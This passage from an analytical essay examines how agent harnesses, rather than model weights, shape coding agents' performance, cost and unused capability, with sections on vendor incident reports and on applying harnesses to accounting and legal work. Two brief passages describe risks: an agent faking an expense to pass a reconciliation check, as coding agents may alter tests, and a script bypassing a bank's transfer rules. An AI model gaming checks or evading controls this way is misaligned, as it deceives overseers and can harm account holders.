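Cursor tried a more expensive model for summarising the history, but Heule and Katz found that it made a negligible difference to quality and dropped the idea. Fixing tool errors may have been more worthwhile. In one concentrated effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors about tenfold. Every tool now works at least 99% of the time, and many work 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, a session with 100 tool calls has a 63% chance of at least one failure at 99% reliability and a 10% chance at 99.9%. Heule and Katz don't report how this affected the amount of code users kept, but they note that a failed call can send an agent completely off course.

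Neither vendors nor outsiders have published many results like these. Zaninotto (2026) examined 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications for *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*. He concluded that about the only thing anyone had properly measured was a comparison of eight harnesses running the same model, with success rates from 68% to 88%. I think this undervalues the controlled studies of 2026 and overrates the comparison, which used only 25 tasks. The best harness completed five more tasks than the worst, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of three or four among eight identical harnesses.

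### When an update made the product worse

Vendors' incident reports are better evidence that harness changes matter to users. In spring 2026, Anthropic looked into complaints that Claude had become worse at coding and traced them to three changes in its products. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected, so the weights weren't the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

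- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. Its own tests had found slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasons for its earlier edits. Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition. The bug also kept the harness from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their allowances faster. It fixed the bug on April 10.
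- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then included one on which the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

The lower effort setting reduced the computation per task, so it isn't strictly a harness change, though users experienced it as one. The March 26 bug is the clearest harness failure of the three, but Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it harmed. The 3% drop was measured in one of several evaluations, so the typical effect may have been smaller.

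Stella Laurenzo, an outside developer, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first (InfoQ, 2026). The shift is consistent with both lower effort and lost reasoning, but session records alone aren't enough to determine which was responsible, or whether the work itself had changed.

Unlike Qwen Code's automated checks, Anthropic's testing included evaluations of the agent's work and everyday use by its own staff, but these did not catch the bug, and neither did code reviews or automated tests. The bug arose only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, which made it hard to reproduce. Many employees were also using different builds from the public one.

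OpenAI investigated reports that Codex had got worse and attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and shifts in behaviour rather than a single large problem (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). New features, such as automatic shortening of the history, had encouraged some of these.

These incidents show that a harness change can make a product noticeably worse even when the model stays the same. A good change might not improve the product by as much, because a working harness has many parts that can break, and fixing one only restores the product's earlier performance.

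### Why growth can't be credited to the harness

Coding products have become much more popular, but that does not by itself show that their harnesses have improved. One public measure of popularity is GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects. Codex had 61,000 stars in February 2026, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues, and 119,000 by late September, according to Zaninotto. OpenCode went from 106,700 to 208,000 over the same period.

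The star counts for Codex and OpenCode both rose by 95%. The two harnesses have different developers and designs, and OpenAI makes its own models for Codex, while OpenCode runs models from other companies. The nearly identical growth suggests shared causes, such as better models and more interest in coding agents. Stars are free and people rarely take them back, so they measure attention more than use. Claude Code had 142,000 stars in September, although its public repository doesn't contain the full program.

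New harness features and new models are also often released together. The table lists some of Claude Code's main dates, taken from Prabaker and Wilson's history and Anthropic's incident report.

| Date | New model | Change to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | First public preview |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | General release, with a version of the harness for other developers to build on |
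| Later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Version 2.0, which lets users return to an earlier point |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Default reasoning effort set to high |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Limits on reply length, removed four days later |

The overlap between model and harness changes is deliberate. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release, and Heule and Katz describe weeks of similar work at Cursor. If sales rise afterwards, the cause could be the model, the harness, the fit between them or the publicity around the launch.

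Revenue is even harder to interpret than popularity, because it also depends on prices and usage limits. For example, Anthropic reset its subscribers' limits on April 23, 2026, which gave them more usage for the same price. Revenue can also rise because a harness has got worse. If a vendor charges by the token, an update like Qwen Code 0.1.5 would increase revenue from the same tasks by about half without solving any more of them, at least until customers noticed.

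A vendor could separate the effect of the harness from that of the model by randomly assigning users to four groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new harness. Prices and limits would have to be the same for everyone. The vendor could then compare how many users renew, how much code they keep and what each merged change costs. It could also see whether the new harness helps only with the new model. The test would need to run for months, since people don't cancel a subscription after one bad session.

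Vendors may already have useful data. The March 26 bug affected only people who returned to sessions after an hour away, so Anthropic could check whether they cancelled more often than similar users the bug didn't affect. OpenCode's users can keep the same model through many updates, so records of their work would help separate the harness's effect from the model's. Neither comparison would be as reliable as a randomised test, because people choose how they work and which model they use.

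### Improvements that don't raise the pass rate

A product can become more useful without solving a larger share of tasks. Suppose a bug fix is worth $5 to a team and the agent succeeds half the time. At $3 per attempt, the team loses an average of 50 cents per task, even before the cost of code review. At $1, it gains $1.50, so the team can use the agent on work that wasn't worth it before, even though the pass rate is the same. Harnesses running the same model have differed in cost by about this much.

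How often an agent interrupts the developer also matters. A benchmark has nobody to approve commands, so the score is the same whether a harness would normally ask for permission once or 20 times. A developer who has to answer 20 requests can't do much else while the agent works. Cursor built a sandbox for agents on users' computers partly to reduce these interruptions.

Access to more of a company's code can let an agent do work it otherwise couldn't. After the March 26 bug, Anthropic tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught it. With access to the other repositories needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to the reviewer. This is only one bug, and the older model's failure suggests that access alone wasn't enough. SWE-bench wouldn't measure this kind of improvement, because each of its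 tasks involves a single repository.

The largest claimed time saving comes from Lopopolo (2026), a post on OpenAI's engineering blog about a team that spent five months building an internal product with Codex writing all the code, including the tests, documentation and monitoring. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. Nobody built the same product by hand to check the estimate, which combines the effects of the model, the harness and the engineers' skill in directing them. Comparing the team with a second one that used the same model and a plain harness would give a much better idea of how much time the harness saved.

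## How much unused value does a fixed model hold?

People who talk about a model's "unused" ability may mean any of three quantities, and the evidence for each is different.

- Shown capability is the pass rate in the harness people use now.
- Reachable capability is the pass rate the same model would have in the best harness anyone could build for it.
- Economic value is what the finished work is worth to somebody, after the cost of producing and checking it.

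Unused capability is the difference between what a model does with its current harness and what it could do with a better one. It counts as unused value only if someone would pay to have the extra tasks done.

Pass rate and value can change independently. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests, so a harness could raise the pass rate mainly by producing more patches that nobody merges. METR also points out that the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. A harness that sent the maintainers' comments back to the model might get more patches merged without changing the pass rate.

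A high score on one benchmark is also a poor guide to an agent's value on other tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional tasks collected from more than 250 industry experts. Codex with GPT-5.5, which scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, earned full credit on 24.0% of the public tasks and on none of the 38 hardest.

### Why there is a minimum but no maximum

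Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks in its old harness and 60 in a new one. The model can solve at least 60, so the old harness left unused the ability to solve at least ten more tasks. This conclusion holds only if both runs use the same weights and the same amount of computation, no answers leaked, and the gain exceeds the normal variation between reruns. If the tasks also guided the design of the new harness, the minimum applies only to those tasks.

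No experiment can establish a maximum for a model's unused value in the same way. If a researcher tries 1,000 harnesses and none of them helps, the next one still might. Liu and Han found that the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was at most about 1 point, but both could lack the same thing, and a harness nobody has written could outperform them by much more.

Reachable capability is also hard to define, because a harness could contain the correct patch for every task and the model would then score 100% by copying. A useful definition has to limit what the harness may contain, for example with HarnessCompass's ban on edits that mention a particular task. Even with that rule, someone has to judge whether an edit gives general advice or the answer to a task.

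When many skilled people try different designs without success, it becomes less likely that a large, easy gain remains. But their failures can't rule one out, which is a problem for safety testing, where people want to know what a model can't do. For this reason, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers would put protections in place at capability levels below those they consider dangerous, since later improvements around the model may raise it to a dangerous level.

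### Points and failures

LangChain's agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of 13.7 points. The original agent failed 47.2% of the tasks, so the new version removed 13.7 ÷ 47.2, or 29%, of the failures. This share makes it easier to compare agents with different starting scores. For example, a rise from 90% to 95% is 5 points, but it removes half of the failures.

The calculation counts every failure as avoidable. If broken tests made a tenth of the tasks impossible, the largest possible gain was 37.2 points, and LangChain's agent achieved 37% of it. The share also doesn't show why the other failures remain. Some of the 33.5% of tasks that LangChain's agent still failed may need a better harness, some a better model, and some a corrected test.

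### One attempt and the best of several

If a model solves a task in some attempts and fails it in others, it has the ability but not the reliability. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. The difference between this five-attempt rate and the single-attempt pass rate, averaged over all tasks, measures how much the model would gain if something could always pick out its successes.

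When Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to pick the best of several attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scores rose by about 14 points. The gain was 14.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.2 for GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the three models. When the models chose among their own answers, they gained only about 4 points on average. Kwok, Li and colleagues found a similar gain using a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 in ForgeCode, which raised its Terminal-Bench score from 81.8% to 86.4%. Most of the possible gain therefore seems out of reach without a better way to recognise a correct answer.

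Changing only the harness could raise performance above the best-of-several score, because extra attempts don't help when the harness blocks the model in the same way every time, as in Shah and Kathrotia's test. But even the best harness might not reach that score, since it uses several times the computation and some of the successes may be lucky guesses that a user couldn't tell from the failures.

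### Spread across harnesses and across models

Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much to the score as the choice of harness. In one harness, OpenClaw, 12 models scored between 4.3% and 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7.

That ratio needs two corrections that work in opposite directions. The first is for group size, because larger groups tend to have wider ranges. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range is 3.3 standard deviations for 12 members, 2.3 for five and 1.7 for three. The standard deviation is then about 5.2 points across models, 2.1 across harnesses with GPT-5.5 and 4.3 across harnesses with Claude Opus 4.7. Models therefore vary 2.4 times as much as harnesses do with GPT-5.5, but only 1.2 times as much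 as harnesses do with Claude Opus 4.7.

The other correction is for chance, since most of the harness comparisons come from single runs. If rerunning the public set's 152 tasks changed 13% of outcomes, the rate on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would differ by about 4.8 points on average, and the best and worst of three by about 3.5. The 4.9-point spread with GPT-5.5 could all be noise, but the 7.2-point spread with Claude Opus 4.7 probably includes a real difference.

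Sun and colleagues also had language models classify the failures of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. They attributed 31% of the failures to missing knowledge or invented data and 47% to a poor approach, and took this as further evidence that the model is the main limit. But the 47% includes the 17% of failures in which the agent stopped early or left out a required deliverable. In another 10% of failures, the output was in the wrong format or place. LangChain and others have added harness checks for these faults, so a better harness might prevent some of them.

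Results on Agents' Last Exam raise doubts about ForgeCode's 21.8-point lead over Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the exam's 105 Linux tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Claude Code passed 16.7% and ForgeCode 13.3%. However, the Terminal-Bench comparison used a different model, and on the exam Claude Code had desktop controls that ForgeCode lacked.

The spread in a model's scores across harnesses reflects only the harnesses that exist. If they were all equally bad, the spread would be zero, but the model could still have a lot of unused capability.

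### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements measured on different benchmarks, so they converted each one into training computation. Their subject was "post-training enhancements", which include prompts, tools and agent loops but also fine-tuning, so it is wider than the harness. The conversion has four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
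2. Measure its performance with the enhancement, p*.
3. Estimate the computation, C′, that would train a model to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is LATS, an agent that builds a tree of partial solutions, tests them and explores the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 prompted with only a few worked examples. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from LATS was above 10.

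LATS also made up to 80 model calls where the plain method needs one, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels, with two calls per option. The gain therefore reflects a trade of more computation during use for less during training, so it doesn't measure what a better harness could do with the same amount of computation.

Estimates can also become enormous when more training would have helped little. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several articles, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, and LATS beat an earlier agent by 39. If every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points, a 39-point gain is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the computation. If GPT-4 had been only 5 points better, the same gain would have been equivalent to more than 60 million times the computation. Davidson and colleagues call the figure of 400 very uncertain because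 it rests on two data points.

Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. These figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. When they repeated their estimate for step-by-step prompting with newer models and different tasks, they found smaller gains.

Release dates allow a similar rough comparison for later coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified leaderboard entries collected by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66.4% in OpenHands, while Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. The better harness slightly more than made up for the older model. Claude 4 Sonnet also benefited from OpenHands, scoring 70.4% with it.

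### Do stronger models have less to gain?

The same leaderboard entries suggest that they do, at least on bug fixes. The table compares three fuller harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Harness | Model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 20% |
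| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 12% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 16% |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 21% |
| "Tools" entry | Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | 5.6 | 17% |

Every harness adds fewer points to the stronger model's score, partly because a stronger model has fewer failures left to remove. The share of failures removed also falls by almost half for SWE-agent and OpenHands, but with the "Tools" entry it barely changes between the two Sonnet models.

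Hu and colleagues also ran their own test on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, however, OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't use a complicated harness and a strong one doesn't need it. That is plausible, but if each score comes from one run, the drop in the Qwen lead could be due to chance alone.

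The harness could affect how many steps and prompt tokens a task took even where the pass rate hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 32 steps and 1.2 million prompt tokens per task in OpenCode, compared with 62 steps and 1.9 million in mini-SWE-agent.

On more open-ended tasks, stronger models gained more. Hu and colleagues used 70 tasks from ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a whole program, and all 54 from GitTaskBench, where it has to work out how to use an existing repository for a practical job. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode, while weaker models gained little or nothing. One possible reason is that developers have trained recent models heavily on bug fixes, so the models need less help with those than with newer kinds of task.

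*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) found the opposite on another set of long tasks, mostly based on computer games. Its harness divides a job into subtasks, checks each one against a written agreement, and makes a new plan when a check fails. Over the 11 tasks listed, Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.72 in Claude Code to 0.82 in the new harness, while the weaker Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 0.45 to 0.74. About 90% of Qwen's gain came from five tasks where it had scored zero or almost zero.

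Token use also moved in opposite directions, with Claude's total falling from 188 million to 106 million and Qwen's rising from 90 million to 344 million. Qwen, the weaker model, could do much more than it had shown, but only with nearly four times as many tokens. Whether strong or weak models gain more on long jobs may depend on what the harness adds. More tools help a model that can already organise its work, while repeated checks and new plans can help one that can't.

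A November 2026 comparison by Ramp, a business-software company, tested models, including some of the strongest, in their vendors' harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the differences with an index of model strength. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses.

| Model | Strength index | Vendor's harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
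|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, strength accounted for about 30% of the variation in the losses (p = 0.051). The evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value alone would indicate, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart before testing it on the same data. Other factors clearly matter too, since GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index but very different losses. The two strongest models in the table are both from Anthropic, so the pattern could partly reflect how different companies train their models to use a command line.

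### One model at 70% and at 100%

Even a strong model can score much lower in a generic harness. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of rule-discovery games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has a *Results* list that shows GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 100% in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness, according to figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the model.

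ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses used with the model, which came out in September. The standard harness has the model write notes as it plays and carries forward only what the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table gives scores and total costs, to the nearest $100, at four of the six reasoning settings.

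| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model did far better in the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness with maximum effort, and it cost less to run. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. Changing the harness around GPT-6 Astra raised its score by 37 points, while moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness raised the score by about 8 points.

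The standard harness therefore left GPT-6 Astra at least 37 points below what it could score on ARC-AGI-3. This gap doesn't measure unused capability in commercial products, because most coding harnesses keep the history that the standard harness discards. When a bug made Claude Code discard the model's old reasoning in March 2026, users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The ARC-AGI-3 gain looks more like fixing a similar fault than discovering a new method.

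ARC Prize reasonably uses a standard harness to compare all models under the same simple conditions, and it now reports both scores. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which covers the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, objects that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model's features. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts that providers may use different settings if they clearly report the settings and costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

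Ramp's generic harness reduced the strongest models' performance only a little, while ARC Prize's reduced GPT-6 Astra's score by more than a third. This is probably because a strong model can write its own commands instead of using special tools, but can't recover earlier reasoning that the harness has discarded.

### If training stopped

These results are compatible with two views of how much is left in a released model.

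On one view, fixed models still hold a lot of unused value. People had GPT-4 Turbo for months before SWE-agent raised its score, and models have kept gaining from harnesses that didn't exist when the models were released. HarnessCompass added 8.8 points on tasks it hadn't used in its search. Even strong models still score about 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench with the best of five attempts than with one. Most harness research has focused on short bug fixes, so there may be more to gain on longer and less familiar work.

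The other view is that most of the gain comes from reaching a competent harness, and that further changes add little. The largest gains came from replacing a harness that crashed, discarded essential information or failed to submit finished work. Products without such faults usually have similar pass rates. Xu's automatic searches started with a 49-line harness and stopped at about the level of Claude Code and Codex.

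The evidence suggests that a competent harness provides most of the gain when a strong model is fixing bugs. That conclusion has much weaker support for long, open-ended jobs, where researchers have run fewer controlled tests and found larger gains.

The amount of unused value in existing models would matter if companies or governments stopped the training of stronger ones. If much remains, developers could keep raising what existing models can do for years with better harnesses. If a competent harness captures most of it, pass rates would largely stop rising once everyone had such a harness. Costs could still fall, and people with poor harnesses or none could catch up. For example, a company whose agent lacks access to its test system could gain a lot without any new research.

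Past gains probably overstate what developers could achieve during a pause in training, because newer models helped produce them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, wrote the Meta-Harness version for Claude Haiku 4.5. Human developers also learn what works by using newer models, then apply it to older ones. During a pause, the best existing model could still improve harnesses for weaker models, but there would be no stronger model to help improve its own harness.

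The most relevant searches are therefore those in which a model tried to improve its own harness. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each gained about 5 points this way, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9. HarnessCompass also used a single model, GPT-5.4, in every role. Even these models may have learned about good harnesses in training, from code and articles that earlier models helped write.

Qwen Code's history is the closest we have to a trial of a pause in new models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no clear rise in one unchanged model's pass rate over 35 releases of the harness, though they could have missed a modest one. The developers weren't trying to get the most out of that model, and they would have much more reason to during a real pause. In a better trial, a team would work on a released model's harness for a year, using only that model and older ones, and each version would be tested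 on new tasks against reruns of the original harness.

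## What makes programming well suited to harness improvements?

Nearly all the controlled evidence on harness changes comes from programming, which may be an unusually easy case. For example, a harness can have the model rerun a failed test only if the project has tests, and it can safely let the model try a risky edit only if someone can restore the old file. Programming has at least six features of this kind, and most other occupations have only some of them. The occupations below are illustrations, and few real jobs fit neatly into one column.

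| Feature of programming | What the harness does with it | Occupation that has it | Occupation that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests that reject wrong work | Sends the model back to work, or picks the best of several attempts | Payroll clerk | Psychotherapist |
| Text files as both material and product | Searches, quotes and edits the work with a few simple tools | Technical writer | Mediator |
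| Cheap undo through version control | Lets the model try a change and drops it if it fails | Video editor | Securities trader |
| Isolated machines for trial runs | Runs the work and shows the model what happens | Power plant operator | Chief executive |
| Public records of past work | Retrieves examples, and gives builders tasks for testing new versions | Patent attorney | Management consultant |
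| Users who can build their own tools | Gains tools, instructions and checks from the people who use it | Actuary | Receptionist |

Automatic tests are probably the most important of the six. Without them, harness evolution gained nothing on average in Wang and colleagues' study. Programmers were writing tests long before language models existed, so a coding harness can often use tests that already exist. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that such preparation makes checking easier. Reading code to see whether it is right is slow, but once someone has written good tests, checking another solution takes seconds. Payroll has a similar check, since pay minus deductions must equal the amount paid out, but psychotherapy lacks one because experts may disagree about whether a treatment worked.

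Programmers work mostly in text files, so a few general tools can cover most of the job. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and for Git, the usual version control program. The same tools would suit a technical writer's work, but a mediator works mainly with spoken conversation, which a harness can't search unless someone records it.

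Version control keeps earlier versions of files, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a payment, so programmers lose much of its protection when their code runs in a live system. Traders have even less protection because nobody can withdraw an order after it has gone through, so a trading harness would need firm limits or human approval before each trade.

Coding agents can work on isolated machines, where mistakes do little harm and several attempts can run in parallel. Simulators give power plant operators a similar way to practice, but a chief executive has no copy of the company on which to test a merger.

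Public records let harness builders measure their work. SWE-bench exists because open-source projects publish bug reports, fixes and tests together. Patent offices likewise publish many applications with the examiners' objections and the attorneys' replies, whereas consultants' reports usually belong to their clients. Public records make imperfect tests, though. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to validate that one change, so the tests can reject other good solutions.

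Programmers can also fix a harness that annoys them. In *SWE-chat*, the agent used a skill (a written guide) in 28% of Claude Code sessions. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches skills shared on GitHub to tasks in 748 occupations to see what work practitioners are automating. GitHub is used mainly by programmers, so the sample probably under-represents everyone else. An actuary often builds spreadsheets and models, while a receptionist usually depends on a booking system that only its vendor can change.

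### Reconciling a company's accounts

Suppose a company's books show $41,300 in its bank account on June 30, but the bank's statement shows $43,115. A clerk has to explain the $1,815 difference. An agent could use the same loop as for the Django bug:

1. The harness sends the model the request, the company's bookkeeping rules and the location of the ledger and the statement.
2. The model asks to read both files. If the statement is a PDF, the harness converts it to a table and checks that the rows add up to the bank's printed totals, which catches most misread digits.
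3. The model writes a script that pairs entries by amount and date. Four discrepancies remain. The books include a $2,400 cheque that the supplier hasn't cashed and a $630 deposit that the bank credited a day later. The bank charged a $45 fee that nobody entered in the books. A customer paid $980, but someone typed $890.
4. The model looks for evidence. The customer's invoice confirms the $980, and the July statement shows the late deposit.
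5. The model corrects a copy of the ledger. Subtracting the fee and adding the missing $90 brings the books to $41,345.
6. The harness runs a check. The bank's balance, minus the uncashed cheque and plus the late deposit, also comes to $41,345. If the two figures differed, the harness would send the model back to step 3.
7. The model reports what it found, and a person approves the corrections before they go into the real ledger.

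The model could pass the check in step 6 by inventing an expense that makes the figures agree, much as a coding agent can alter a test. The harness can make this harder by requiring a document for every correction. But a fraudulent payment that appears in both the books and the bank's records would still pass, and finding it would take other evidence.

Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* describes a similar job. Its author, who has no coding experience, had Claude Code draft a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, and reports that it got everything right. That is one person's judgement of one filing, but it shows that people who don't program can get some benefit from a coding harness.

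### Advising a client on a contract

Suppose a small software firm asks its lawyer whether to sign a three-year contract with a large customer. The contract makes the firm liable without limit if it loses the customer's data.

The job is harder from the first step. The contract is a text file, but good advice also depends on how badly the firm needs the customer, what its insurance covers and how much risk its owners can bear. The harness could have the model ask the owners about these before it starts, but they may not know.

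The next few steps go well. The model can search for every clause that mentions liability, follow the cross-references, and look up the law if it has access to a legal database. It can then draft a memo and a replacement clause that limits the firm's liability to one year's fees.

A program can check that the memo quotes the contract correctly, that the cases it cites exist and that the new clause uses the contract's defined terms. These checks are useful, but a memo could pass all of them and still give bad advice. Good lawyers might disagree about whether to insist on the limit or accept the risk to win the customer. Later events may not show whether the advice was good either, because careless and sound advice have the same result if the firm never loses any data.

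The law firm could list its usual positions, such as refusing unlimited liability for lost data, and have the harness compare each draft with the list. Wei describes this kind of preparation, which turns part of the lawyer's judgement into a check. The list doesn't cover when to make an exception, which may be exactly what the client wants to know. Changes also become hard to undo earlier than in programming. The agent can rewrite a draft many times, but once the firm has offered the customer a concession, it is difficult to take back.

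A better harness could therefore help with both jobs. It can keep the model working on the accounts until the figures agree. It can also save the lawyer reading and drafting time on the contract, but the lawyer still has to judge the advice.

### The argument from automatic checking

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that AI advances fastest on tasks that a model can practise. It must be possible to start again, to make many attempts and to score each attempt automatically. Wei makes a similar claim, which he calls "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

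- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The reconciliation meets at least the first three, while the contract advice fails the first.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so the pattern supports his law less than it seems to.

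Both arguments are about training, but a distinction Kim makes in *rethinking verifiability* helps apply them to a fixed model. Some tasks come with their own check, such as fixing a bug that has tests. For others, a check exists only for similar problems, such as old competition problems with an answer key. A laboratory can use the key to train a model, but a harness can't use it on a new problem. Kim adds that an agent can create its own checks as it works, for example on parts of a problem. The script in the accounts example does this.

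### The argument that coding agents are general workers

Treybig, in *all agents will become coding agents*, argues that a model with files, a command line and the ability to write code is powerful even when the task needs no code. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) uses a bank to illustrate why. An ordinary banking agent has fixed tools for actions such as reading a balance or transferring money. A coding agent can write a new script when no tool fits, so in theory it could work in any software environment. But the fixed tools also contain rules that block prohibited transfers, and a script might bypass those rules unless the bank's own systems enforce them.

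Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, calls Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool. Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, seemed to him much the same harness with a friendlier interface and a sandbox already set up. He asked it which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 searches to see which he had already published, and gave a useful answer. But one of its top three suggestions was a set of instructions he had published elsewhere and never meant for his blog. There was no test to catch the mistake, but Willison recognized it because he knew his own plans.

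OpenAI, which sells Codex, goes further in *the next era of knowledge work*. It presents Codex as the redesign that office work has needed, comparable to the redesign of factories around electric motors. But OpenAI also observes that earlier software made drafting easier, which led to more drafts and more rounds of review. Agents could have the same effect wherever a person still has to check their work.

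The two arguments are largely compatible, because one is about whether a model can reach the work and act on it, and the other is about whether anyone can easily tell that the result is right. Judging by Cowork, file access and a sandbox seem fairly easy to bring to other office jobs. Good checks are harder, because someone who knows the job has to decide what to check. This applies to programming too. Keles argues in a blog post that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same system, so the tests depend on the judgement of whoever wrote them.

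### How much work could a machine check?

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how easily AI could be trained on different tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, rated 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Tasks that need a human body, 43.9% of those with valid scores, got zero. The model rated each of the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties that would make it easier to train an AI on the task.

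Access to tools and having a concrete product to grade scored highest, at 6.6 each. Ease of verification averaged only 5.2, the second lowest of the eight. This supports the view that giving an agent access to office work is easier than checking what it produces. At least a quarter of the digital tasks, or about 14% of all the tasks, scored 7 or more for verification, but even a score of 7 doesn't mean a program could do all the checking.

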